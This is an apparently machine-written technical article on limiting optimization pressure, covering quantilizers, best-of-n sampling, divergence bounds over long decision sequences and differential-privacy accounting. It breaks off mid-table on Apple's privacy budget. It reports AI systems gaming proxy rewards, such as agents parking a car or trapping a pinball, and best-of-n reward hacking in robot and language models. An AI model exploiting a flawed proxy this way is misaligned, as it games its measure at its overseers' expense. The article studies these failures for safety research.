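# Cumulative optimization pressure across repeated bounded decisions

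## Limiting how hard a system optimizes one decision

Optimization pressure is an informal term for how selectively an AI system picks actions that score well. A system applies little pressure if it takes any decent action, and a great deal if it searches millions of plans and carries out the one that scores best. Under high pressure, the outcome depends heavily on whether the score was right, so researchers have proposed capping the pressure on each decision. Cumulative optimization pressure is the pressure that builds up when a system makes many decisions, each within its cap. The mathematics for one decision is short and mostly settled, and the theory of longer runs builds on it.

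A delivery firm might let software choose a van's route. The software has a *world model*, which predicts the results of an action. In this case, it is a traffic model that predicts how long each route takes. The software ranks the routes by predicted minutes saved. That score is a *proxy*, an imperfect measure of what the firm wants, because it ignores accidents, which the firm also cares about. Limiting optimization also requires a *base policy*, a reference way of acting that people trust to be acceptably safe. Here it could be the mix of routes that experienced drivers take.

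### Why the top-scoring option is usually overrated

An option can reach the top of a ranking because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose three routes take exactly the same time, and the model's estimate for each has an independent, unbiased, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one minute. The lowest of the three estimates is still, on average, 0.85 minutes too low, and this error grows with the number of routes. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the resulting disappointment in decision analysis, where analysts rank alternatives by estimated value and pick the highest.

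A model that is accurate on average over its training data can still be badly wrong about the treatment that optimization selects. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an accurate, stable and calibrated model, trained on randomized data, and uses it to choose the treatment with the best predicted outcome. In some versions, the model predicts that the chosen treatment will produce at least three quarters of the best achievable outcome, but the true outcome is zero.

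Something similar happens with world models that research groups have released for robot planning. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied a standard planner that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again near those, and repeats. They executed the plan after every round. On 148 problems of steering through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. In all 61 cases on this task where they could compare a plan that worked with a later one that failed, the model predicted a lower cost for the one that failed.

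### The quantilizer

One response is to avoid always choosing the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed the *quantilizer* in a 2016 workshop paper. A q-quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by the proxy, keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base policy's probability, and samples one of them in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1, it imitates the base policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that the base policy sometimes takes.

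Write b(a) for the probability of action a under the base policy and π(a) for its probability under the optimized policy. The quantilizer gives a kept action the probability b(a)/q, or less if the action straddles the cutoff, and gives every other action zero. So no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was. Now let c(a) be a cost that the proxy ignores, and assume it is never negative. Then

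Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (b(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) Σ b(a) c(a).

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base policy. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the hidden cost c is or which actions incur it. For example, if drivers have one accident per thousand trips and each accident costs one unit, the base policy's expected cost is 0.001 per trip, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected cost of at most 0.01. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives a factor of 100 for q = 0.01.

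A small table of routes illustrates this. Its last two columns apply to best-of-n sampling, a different kind of limit discussed below.

| Route | Predicted minutes saved | Base policy | 0.1-quantilizer | Its log ratio | Best of 10 | Its log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | −∞ | 0.006 | −4.60 |
| Ring road | 3 | 0.30 | 0 | −∞ | 0.343 | 0.13 |
| Back streets | 6 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.250 | 1.61 |
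| Riverside lane | 8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 0.401 | 2.08 |

Suppose accidents happen only on the riverside lane, on one in fifty of the trips that use it. The drivers' expected cost is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, and the quantilizer's is 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.01, which equals the bound. A maximizer always takes the lane, so its expected cost is 0.02. That is just twice the quantilizer's cost, but the gap is this small only because the drivers use the lane fairly often. If they had taken it once in a thousand trips and crashed every time, their expected cost would still be 0.001, but a maximizer would crash on every trip and the quantilizer on at most one in a hundred.

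This also explains why a quantilizer draws at random. A system that settles on one action multiplies that action's probability by 1/b(a), which is very large when every action is rare. Among all policies that keep every ratio at or below 1/q, none has a higher expected proxy score than the quantilizer, because it starts with the highest-scoring actions and gives each as much probability as the cap allows until none is left. In the table, it saves a predicted 7 minutes on average, compared with 1.6 for the drivers.

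### Measuring distance from the base policy

The *log ratio* of an action is ln(π(a)/b(a)), the logarithm of the factor by which the action's probability has changed. Three summaries of it recur throughout the subject.

*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the average log ratio when the optimized policy draws the actions, Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/b(a)). With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. *Max divergence* is the largest log ratio over all actions. *Chi-squared divergence* is Σ (π(a) − b(a))²/b(a), which is one less than the average of π(a)/b(a) under the optimized policy.

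For the quantilizer in the table, KL divergence and max divergence are both ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and chi-squared divergence is 9. KL and max divergence belong to a family that *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) surveys. KL has order one, max divergence has order infinity, and the value never falls as the order rises. When one distribution is another restricted to a set of probability q, as with a quantilizer that has a clean cutoff, every order gives ln(1/q). For most other policies, KL and max divergence differ. The best-of-10 policy has a KL divergence of 1.26 nats, a max divergence of 2.08 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 3.86.

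KL divergence can be much smaller than max divergence, and the gap matters for safety. Suppose the base policy takes an action that does one unit of harm once in a million decisions, while an optimized policy takes it once in a hundred and otherwise behaves the same. The action is now 10,000 times more likely, but the KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats because the log ratio is close to zero 99% of the time. A cap on KL divergence would have to be very tight to rule this policy out. Max divergence (9.2 nats) and chi-squared divergence (about 100) are both large for this policy. A cap on chi-squared divergence also gives a useful bound on expected harm when the variance of harm under the base policy is low. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, expected harm can rise by at most the square root of the product of that variance and the chi-squared divergence.

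### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling limits optimization by restricting the search to n actions drawn from the base policy. The system scores them all and takes the highest-scoring one. The method is commonly used with language models, where the base policy is the model's ordinary way of producing responses and a second, learned model scores them.

Best-of-n can select an action a only if a appears among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n·b(a). So best-of-n makes no action more than n times as likely as it is under b, and its expected hidden cost is at most n times the expected hidden cost under b. A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same bound.

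The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the base policy is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. The derivation represents each action by its rank u, the fraction of the base policy's probability that scores below it. Under the base policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the log ratio of its density to the uniform density is ln n + (n−1) ln u. The average of ln u under the density of the highest draw is −1/n, so the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence, is ln n − (n−1)/n. At n = 10, the bound is 1.40 nats.

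Several papers treated the formula as the exact KL divergence. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely responses, and the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, showed that the formula is exact when the scores vary continuously and each response has its own score. It is close for long texts, where the same response hardly ever comes up twice. With only four routes, repeats are common, so the true value is 1.26 rather than the formula's 1.40. Mroueh also showed that chi-squared divergence is at most (n−1)²/(2n−1), or 4.26 for n = 10, and that max divergence is at most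 ln n.

With continuous scores, a 0.1-quantilizer and best-of-10 sampling both make any action at most ten times as likely as it is under the base policy. Which one looks better depends on the measure. The quantilizer's choice falls on average at the 95th percentile of the base policy's scores, compared with about the 91st for best-of-10. But best-of-10 stays closer to the base policy, with a KL divergence of 1.40 nats compared with the quantilizer's 2.30.

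None of this determines how large n should be. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the problem to learned scores that are accurate only on typical samples from the base policy, and a larger n makes it more likely that an atypical sample is chosen. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) that as n grows, the expected true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. In practice, it usually rises and then falls.

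Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested this on simulated robot arms. They used a simulator with deliberate errors to choose among up to 75 candidate movements. Across 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 still raised safe completion slightly, from 43.8% to 47.0%. But the gain reversed on some tasks. In one group involving human safety, safe completion fell from 82% at 30 candidates to 70% at 75, and safety violations rose from 10% of episodes to 18%. Khattar and colleagues highlighted that group because it shows the effect strongly, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens.

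### What the guarantee needs

The 1/q bound is useful only when the base cost is low. If drivers had an accident on one trip in five, the bound for q = 0.1 would be two accidents per trip, which rules out nothing. The bound also weakens as the target result gets rarer. A result that the base policy produces once in a million tries needs a q of about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows a million times the base cost. So quantilizers suit tasks where doing somewhat better than the demonstrators is enough.

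The less obvious condition is that the hidden cost must be one-sided. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits the true reward into an explicit part, the proxy, and an unknown implicit part, and assumes that the implicit part averages at least −k under the base policy. If the implicit part is never positive, a quantilizer's true reward is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q, and quantilizing gives the best guarantee available. If the implicit part can be positive but never exceeds c, the lower bound falls by a further (1−q)c/q.

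It fails in two other cases. In the first, hidden gains have no ceiling but hidden losses cannot exceed c. A plain maximizer then loses at most c and an imitator at most k, and one of those two always has a better guarantee than anything in between. In the second, hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, and only exact imitation has any guarantee. For example, a base policy might choose equally often between two routes, one with a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other with a hidden cost of 1,000. Its hidden effects average zero, so it looks harmless. A 0.5-quantilizer whose proxy prefers the harmful route takes that route every time and loses 1,000, and the loss could be made arbitrarily large by changing the example's numbers.

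How often real tasks are one-sided is an open question. Carey's companion post, *when to use quantilization*, treats fully general, autonomous tasks as two-sided, because ordinary actions can have large downstream effects in either direction. The remaining candidates are narrower tasks, in which the demonstrators state what matters or show it through their actions.

Carey also ran an early experiment, using networks that are small by today's standards, in three video-game environments with deliberately poor proxies. In Mountain Car the true aim was to get a car over a hill quickly, and the proxy was how far right it stood. In Hopper a one-legged robot had to travel without falling, and the proxy was how far it leaned forward. In Video Pinball the proxy was the game's score, which left out a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. Agents trained on the proxy alone parked the car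 on the right-hand hill, made the robot lean forward and fall over, and trapped the pinball. The quantilizers, which learned to imitate the best-scoring fraction of between 380 and 3,835 human games, beat these optimizers in all three environments.

Compared with plain imitation, quantilizers clearly did better only in Hopper, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two environments. This doesn't match the theory, because the guarantee applies only in Video Pinball, the one environment of the three where the hidden cost is one-sided. Carey pointed to two sources of error that the theorems don't cover: the quantilizers used only a sample of the base policy, and the networks only approximated the distribution they were meant to copy. The experiments are therefore decent evidence against maximizing a bad proxy, but weak evidence that quantilizing is better than imitating people.

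Each of those games took many moves. Carey applied a theory of single decisions to them by treating a whole policy, from the first move to the last, as one action. Deployed systems seldom choose a whole policy at once. In experiments by Khattar and colleagues, robot arms made a new choice every five control steps, up to forty times in an episode. With more candidates to choose from, more episodes contained two or more unsafe movements that the simulator had classified as safe. Taylor had already found that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI noted when it announced the quantilizer paper. A route planner with q = 0.1 makes its thousandth choice under the same cap as its first, but this leaves open what the cap guarantees about all thousand choices together.

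## How limits on single decisions add up over a sequence

A whole run of decisions has a probability under each policy, just as a single action does. Suppose a run consists of T decisions, with actions a₁, a₂, …, a_T. Each policy's probability of producing the run is a product with one factor per decision. The factor is the probability of the action given the history h_t, meaning everything that happened before decision t. Dividing one product by the other and taking logarithms gives a sum:

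ln(π(run)/b(run)) = Σ ln(π(a_t | h_t)/b(a_t | h_t)).

The log ratio of a run is the sum of the log ratios of its decisions. Events outside the system's control, such as traffic, add nothing to the sum. Given the same history, traffic has the same probabilities whichever policy picks the route, so they cancel in the ratio.

### The two basic rules

A *composition rule* takes bounds on single decisions and gives a bound on the sequence. Averaging the sum above over the runs that the optimized policy produces gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

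KL(run) = E_π[Σ KL_t(h_t)],

where KL_t(h_t) is the divergence between the two policies at decision t after history h_t. If a per-decision limit keeps this below k nats after every possible history, the KL divergence of the whole run is at most Tk.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) uses the chain rule to reduce the risk that a language model reproduces copyrighted text. The base policy is a second language model that the method treats as safe. At each step, the method limits the KL divergence between its distribution for the next token (a word or part of a word) and the safe model's. If these limits sum to K nats, its distribution over whole texts is within K nats of the safe model's. The theorem requires each limit to hold after every possible beginning of the text, including unlikely ones.

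The rule for max divergence comes from taking the largest value of the sum of log likelihood ratios instead of its average. This is never more than the sum of the largest values at each step, so max divergences add at most linearly, and the limits on likelihood ratios multiply. If no action ever becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, no sequence of T actions becomes more than (1/q)^T times as likely.

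The two rules can give very different totals. Suppose route software chooses one route a day. It copies the drivers on dry days and acts as a 0.1-quantilizer on rainy days, which are one day in ten on average. Over 100 days, its KL divergence is 100 × 0.1 × 2.30, or 23 nats. Its max divergence is 230 nats, because it could rain every day.

If the decisions are independent, the total divergence is exactly the sum of the divergences for each decision, as Van Erven and Harremoës showed for the whole Rényi family. If later decisions depend on earlier ones, a similar rule holds for Rényi orders between KL and max divergence, but *Shifted Composition III* (2024) points out that a supremum replaces the expectation. The bound therefore uses the worst history instead of an average over histories.

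Chi-squared divergence grows much faster. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) gives the Rényi divergence of order two as ln(1 + χ²), so 1 + χ² multiplies across independent decisions. One best-of-10 choice with continuous scores has a chi-squared divergence of 4.26. Two such choices together have a divergence of 26.7, and a hundred have about 10⁷².

These bounds all hold for every run. Privacy researchers have found that a bound can grow more slowly than T if it is allowed to fail with a small probability.

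### Harm that adds up and harm that depends on the pattern

What the multiplied ratios mean for safety depends on how harm arises. Taylor studied a sequence of independent games, in which no choice affects the situation in a later game. If the hidden cost of the sequence is a sum of costs, each depending on one choice, the single-decision bound applies to each term:

E_π[Σ c(a_t)] ≤ Σ (1/q) E_b[c(a_t)] = (1/q) × the base policy's expected total.

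The factor is 1/q for a sequence of any length. Over a thousand trips, if the expected number of accidents is one for the drivers, it is at most ten for a 0.1-quantilizer. This bound depends on the independence condition, because if early choices changed the conditions of later trips, the base policy's expected number of accidents on those trips could rise too.

Harm can also depend on the combination of choices. In the earlier table of routes, the back streets and the riverside lane make up the top 10% of the drivers' choices. Suppose both routes cross an old bridge that collapses if 30 or more of 100 trips use it. If drivers choose independently, about 10 of the 100 trips cross the bridge, and the chance of 30 or more is about one in 40 million. A 0.1-quantilizer crosses it on all 100 trips, so the bridge always collapses, even though no single crossing is harmful and each choice stays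 within its limit.

The worst case is a harm that occurs only if all 100 choices fall in the top tenth. This happens with probability 0.1¹⁰⁰ under the base policy and with certainty under the quantilizer. The quantilizer therefore makes the harm 10¹⁰⁰ times as likely, a factor of exactly (1/q)^T.

Taylor's example of two games shows that the problem comes from limiting each choice separately. In each game, the system names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base policy picks uniformly. If the system quantilizes each game separately with q = 0.125, both numbers are always above 0.875, which happens 1 time in 64 under the base policy. If all the harm comes from such pairs, expected harm is 64 times the base level. If the system quantilizes pairs of numbers by their total, with the same q, it samples from all pairs that sum to at least 1.5, and expected harm is only 8 times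 the base level. The system also earns less this way, averaging about 1.67 in total, compared with 1.875 for separate choices and 1 for the base policy.

In another of Taylor's examples, software buys or sells one share every minute, and the base policy picks either with equal probability. Unknown to the designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the result as a program. If the software's trades encode a dangerous program, each trade is at most twice as likely as under the base policy. If the harm from each trade simply added up, expected harm would at most double, but the full sequence is 2^1,000,000 times as likely as under the base policy.

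As Taylor noted, a system that quantilized each trade independently would not write such a program, because it would have no reason to pick the trades that encode it. Taylor guessed that independent quantilization is usually not dangerous, and left open whether some assumption weaker than additive costs could justify it. The bridge example is a reason for caution, because the pattern there needs no planning. A proxy that favours the same kind of action every time will produce a long streak of that action, which the base policy may never do.

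### How a small drift becomes a large one

The bridge example involved strong selection at every decision. Very weak selection can have a similar effect if there are enough decisions.

Suppose an operator adjusts the water level of a reservoir once an hour. Under the base policy, each adjustment is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one centimetre, whatever the current level. An optimized policy changes only the mean, raising it to 0.05 centimetres. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the KL divergence is half the square of the shift measured in standard deviations. Here it is 0.05²/2, or 0.00125 nats per adjustment. Someone who saw a single adjustment and guessed which policy made it would be right only 51% of the time.

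The shift in the average level grows in proportion to the number of adjustments, T, while the standard deviation of the level grows only as √T. After 10,000 adjustments, which take a little over a year, the level under the base policy has a standard deviation of 100 centimetres. The average level under the optimized policy is 500 centimetres higher, or five standard deviations.

| Adjustments | Total KL (nats) | Shift in standard deviations | Chance that the base policy ends above the optimized policy's average |
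|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 1 | 16% |
| 1,600 | 2 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 3,600 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 12.5 | 5 | 0.00003% |

If water flows over the dam once it rises 500 centimetres above its starting level, the base policy ends the period with a flood about 3 times in 10 million, while the optimized policy does so half the time. The total divergence between the two policies is 12.5 nats.

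The drift has this effect because the base policy never corrects the level. Suppose the operator also removes 1% of any excess every hour, and the optimized policy does the same. The average level then settles only 5 centimetres too high, about 0.7 standard deviations, even though the total KL divergence after 10,000 adjustments is still 12.5 nats. A large total divergence therefore permits a large change in outcomes but doesn't imply one.

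### What a total budget guarantees about rare events

A bound on total KL divergence limits how likely any event can become. The derivation uses an inequality that comes from the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For any quantity f that one can calculate from a run,

E_π[f] ≤ KL(run) + ln E_b[e^f].

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses the formula to train robots that can cope with errors in their simulator. The simulator's predictions take the place of the base policy, and training favours the worst predictions within a KL budget.

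Let p be the probability of some event under the base policy, and set f to ln(1/p) if the event happens and to zero otherwise. Under the base policy, the average of e^f is then p × (1/p) + (1 − p), which is less than 2. If the run's total KL divergence is at most K,

P_π(event) ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

For the reservoir, K is 12.5 and ln(1/p) is about 15.1, so the upper bound on the chance of a flood is 88%, while the true chance is 50%. A direct calculation with two outcomes, flood and no flood, tightens the upper bound slightly, to 86%. It also shows that any policy that causes the flood half the time must have a total KL divergence of at least 6.8 nats. The steady drift used nearly twice that, so another policy could cause a flood just as often with less divergence.

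An accident's low base probability p offers little protection under a KL budget, because ln(1/p) grows slowly as p shrinks. Suppose an accident has a base probability of one in a million per run, and the operator wants to keep it below one in a hundred. The two-outcome calculation gives a maximum total of about 0.08 nats. Over 10,000 decisions, that is 8 millionths of a nat per decision, which in the reservoir example would allow a shift of 0.004 standard deviations.

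A cap on max divergence gives a simpler bound, P_π(event) ≤ e^D × p, where D is the run's max divergence. Under this bound, the same target allows 9.2 nats in total. Spread evenly over 10,000 decisions, this limit prevents any action from becoming more than about 0.1% more likely at any step.

### The price of a fixed total

A budget for the whole run keeps the total at K however many decisions there are, so these bounds don't grow, but the proxy score is lower.

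Suppose the proxy score of a run is the sum of T independent scores, each normally distributed under the base policy with standard deviation σ. Let S be the total gain over the base policy's average. Setting f = λS in the same inequality, for any positive λ, gives

E_π[S] ≤ K/λ + λσ²T/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2K/T)/σ, where it equals σ√(2KT). A policy can reach this bound by raising the mean score of every decision by σ√(2K/T), which uses K/T nats each time. Such a policy multiplies each option's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the option's score. Kim and Sreenath derive this exponential form as the optimum under a KL budget. For scores that aren't normally distributed, the formula is a good approximation when K/T is small.

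With a limit of k nats per decision, by contrast, the total gain is Tσ√(2k), which grows in proportion to T. If the limit is 2 nats per decision, a system gains 2σ each time, or 200σ over 100 decisions and 20,000σ over 10,000. If the limit is 2 nats for the whole run, it gains 20σ over 100 decisions and 200σ over 10,000, so its average gain per decision falls from 0.2σ to 0.02σ. Under this whole-run limit, the system does little more than imitate the base policy on a very long run.

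This is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a system to run for months. Per-decision limits are appealing because they avoid it, letting the system keep improving on the base policy at the same rate. But most of that extra gain comes from letting the total divergence grow too large to guarantee much about rare harms that many decisions cause together.

### Limiting actions or limiting whole policies

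A designer can also apply the quantilizer to complete policies instead of single actions, as Carey did in the video-game experiments. Each run is then at most 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, so expected harm is at most 1/q times its base level, even if the harm depends on a combination of choices.

The table below compares four limits over 100 independent decisions, assuming scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one. The last column gives the bound on the probability of an event that the base policy causes once in a million runs.

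| Limit | Expected gain in proxy score | Largest likelihood ratio of a run | Bound on the one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 for each action | 175 | 10¹⁰⁰ | None |
| q = 0.977 for each action | 5.5 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| q = 0.1 for the whole policy | 17.5 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2.30 nats of KL for the whole run | 21.5 | Unlimited | About 1 in 5 |

The second row shows the separate limits needed for a whole-run factor of 10. Each limit must be the hundredth root of 0.1, or about 0.977, so the system can discard only the worst 2.3% of options at each decision. Choosing a whole policy gains about three times as much with the same guarantee, because the policy can combine very good actions with ordinary ones as long as the total is high. The KL budget allows a slightly larger gain, but its guarantee about rare events is far weaker.

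A policy that takes 100 actions at the 99th percentile is far above the 99th percentile of policies. If scores are normally distributed, each action is 2.33 standard deviations above the average action. Together, the 100 actions give a total score 23.3 standard deviations above the average run, which the base policy would essentially never produce. A 99th-percentile policy is only 2.33 standard deviations above the average run, which would take 100 actions at about the 59th percentile.

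Limiting individual actions can still be useful, because some tasks, such as finding a cure for a disease, call for results that people acting normally would almost never reach. A whole-policy quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make such a result at most ten times likelier, so a one-in-a-trillion chance would rise to no more than one in a hundred billion. A sequence of fairly ordinary actions might reach the cure. But it could also reach other unusual outcomes, and the quantilizer's guarantee no longer covers them.

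Choosing whole policies also requires more from the world model, which has to rank complete runs instead of the next step. A policy can include responses to events, such as a detour if a road closes, so the system doesn't have to fix every action in advance. But if it stops halfway and chooses again from the top tenth of the remaining policies, it has made two selections, and the bound on the likelihood ratio rises from 10 to 100.

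### Best-of-n applied block by block

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a practical middle ground between choosing each token and choosing a whole response. A language model draws n possible continuations of a fixed number of tokens, a second model scores them, and the system keeps the best one and repeats the process from there. This blockwise method matched the reward of ordinary best-of-n while using up to ten times fewer candidates. For long texts, it also lets a user start reading after the first block instead of waiting for n complete responses.

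The improvement has a cost in divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of the blockwise method is at most

(expected number of blocks) × (ln n − (n−1)/n).

The proof applies the single-choice bound to the first block, then repeats the argument for the rest of the text, as in the chain rule. The number of blocks appears as a multiplier because choosing block by block is similar to searching a tree. With 2 candidates for each of 15 blocks, a system scores only 30 candidates, but this approximates a search over 2^15, or 32,768, complete responses.

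*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports values of this bound for a blockwise method that tries to raise the lowest score among several objectives. The values below are for blocks of 16 tokens.

| Candidates per block | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Reward on the worst objective |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 18.1 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 27.7 | 1.27 |

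Dividing each bound by the single-choice formula gives about 15 blocks per response. The bound for one choice among 16 complete responses would be 1.8 nats. A system would have to compare about three trillion complete responses to reach a bound of 27.7 nats with a single choice. Going from 2 candidates per block to 16 multiplied the bound by almost ten but less than doubled the reward.

These figures are upper bounds, because the true divergence of a blockwise method is hard to measure and may be much lower. Even so, Mudgal and colleagues considered only values below 10 nats in their experiments, reasoning that models show clear signs of overfitting to the score beyond that point. For responses of 15 blocks, the bound is below 10 nats with four candidates per block and above 10 with five. Shorter blocks would lower the number of candidates that keeps the bound under 10 nats, because the same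 text would contain more choices.

The formula also applies outside language. If the 75 candidate movements in the experiments by Khattar and colleagues are independent draws from the robot arm's ordinary policy, the bound is 3.3 nats for one choice and 133 nats for an episode of forty choices.

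## What privacy budget accounting offers and where it stops helping

Every statistic a hospital publishes about its patients reveals a little about each of them. Privacy researchers have developed detailed rules for adding up these small disclosures, which they measure as log ratios. Those rules are therefore a natural place to look for tighter bounds on long runs of optimized decisions.

The rules belong to *differential privacy*, a definition that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006. It compares two *neighbouring datasets*, which differ in one person's record. An analysis is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set G of possible outputs,

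P(output from x is in G) ≤ e^ε × P(output from x′ is in G) + δ.

The same condition must hold with x and x′ swapped. If δ is zero, changing one record can make an output at most e^ε times more or less likely. Privacy researchers call the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities the *privacy loss*, so ε limits it in both directions. The parameter δ is roughly the probability that the loss exceeds ε.

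### How privacy losses add up

Under *basic composition*, the ε values of a sequence of analyses add up, and so do the δ values. If the hospital answers 10,000 queries with ε = 0.01 each, the total ε is 100. That allows an output to become e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times more likely, a limit too loose to protect anyone.

*Advanced composition* gives a much smaller total in exchange for a small extra failure probability δ′. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2023), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, state it as

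ε_total = √(2 ln(1/δ′) Σ ε_t²) + Σ ε_t (e^ε_t − 1)/(e^ε_t + 1).

For the hospital's 10,000 queries, the sum of the squares is 10,000 × 0.0001, or 1. With δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the first term is √27.6, or 5.26, and the second is 0.50. The total is about 5.8 instead of 100.

A biased coin shows why the total privacy loss from many analyses is usually much smaller than the sum of their individual limits. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes a theorem by Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath that reduces every differentially private analysis to a simple random signal. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.01, the signal is a coin that lands heads 50.25% of the time for one dataset and 49.75% for its neighbour. The log of the ratio between the two datasets' probabilities is +0.01 for heads and −0.01 for tails. These nearly cancel, leaving an average of 0.00005 per flip. Over 10,000 flips, the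 total log ratio averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. It could reach 100, the sum of the individual ε values, only if every flip came up heads.

The first term of the formula grows with the square root of the number of queries, but the second grows in direct proportion to it and eventually becomes larger. After a million queries at ε = 0.01, the terms are 53 and 50, for a total of 103, compared with 10,000 under basic composition. To keep the total fixed over T queries, ε must fall in proportion to 1/√T, rather than 1/T as under basic composition.

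*Rényi accounting*, which Lécuyer (2021) explains in *Practical Privacy Filters and Odometers with Rényi Differential Privacy*, reaches similar totals by addition. An analyst picks an order α, adds up the Rényi divergences of that order, and converts the sum to an ordinary ε by adding ln(1/δ)/(α − 1). *Zero-concentrated* differential privacy uses one number, ρ, to bound the divergence of every order α by ρα. An analysis with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0 has a ρ of at most ε²/2, or 0.00005, so 10,000 of them have a total ρ of at most 0.5. The converted bound is 0.5α + 13.8/(α − 1), which reaches its minimum, again 5.8, at an order of about 6.3. Lécuyer notes that in practice, tracking many orders often gives a lower total than advanced composition, because some analyses have much lower divergences than their ε alone would suggest.

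### Budgets chosen along the way

These theorems let an analyst choose each query after seeing earlier answers. But the formula for advanced composition requires the number of queries and the ε of each to be fixed at the start. Rogers and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps asking until an answer passes some threshold, which takes a number of queries that nobody knows in advance.

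Rogers and colleagues showed that waiting until the analyst stops and then putting the values actually used into the formula works for basic composition but fails for advanced composition. The running total of the log ratios is a random walk, and advanced composition limits how high it is likely to be at one time chosen beforehand. An analyst who can stop at any time can wait for an unusually high point. Basic composition doesn't have this problem, because its total covers the worst case on every path.

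Rogers and colleagues proposed two tools for budgets that depend on earlier results. A *filter* takes a budget set in advance and stops the process before the total privacy loss exceeds it. An *odometer* needs no preset budget and reports an upper bound on the loss so far. This bound must hold at every step at once with high probability, which is harder to achieve. They proved that for some parameters it has to be slightly looser than a filter's, though only by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the size of the dataset.

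Their filter had large constants, which Whitehouse and colleagues removed. Under the improved rule, the analyst must stop before

√(2 ln(1/δ) Σ ε_t²) + ½ Σ ε_t² > ε,

where the sums include the next query as well as all earlier ones. For a budget of 5.76 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the squares can add up to 1. The analyst could ask 10,000 queries at 0.01 or 100 at 0.1. They could also ask 5,000 at 0.01, study the answers, and then decide to ask 50 more at 0.1. The flexibility costs essentially nothing compared with fixing everything in advance.

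Lécuyer's even simpler filter adds Rényi divergences at a chosen order and blocks any query that would push the sum over the limit. In one test, a program that used the filter to adjust its settings while training an image classifier raised accuracy by more than 2.5% for the same total privacy loss.

Privacy bounds calculated after the fact need more care. A sound differential privacy guarantee should still hold after *post-processing*, which means doing anything to an output without going back to the data. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (Räisä, Koskela and Honkela, 2026) examines guarantees whose ε depends on the result. Post-processing preserves the strict version, which never fails, but not a popular version that can fail with probability δ. The paper develops theory for a version based on Rényi divergence that post-processing does preserve, and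 points out that odometers can supply after-the-fact guarantees.

### Apple's daily allowance

Privacy accounting also needs a limit on total privacy loss. In 2016, Apple began using differential privacy to collect data such as which emoji people type. Tang, Korolova and colleagues reverse-engineered the software to find out how much privacy loss it permitted (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

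Each item a device sent had an ε of 1 or 2, and the code fixed the maximum at 2 per item. But the software could send several items a day, as the table shows for the four uses Apple had first announced.

| Type of data | ε per item | Items added to the allowance each day | Permitted ε per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
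| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

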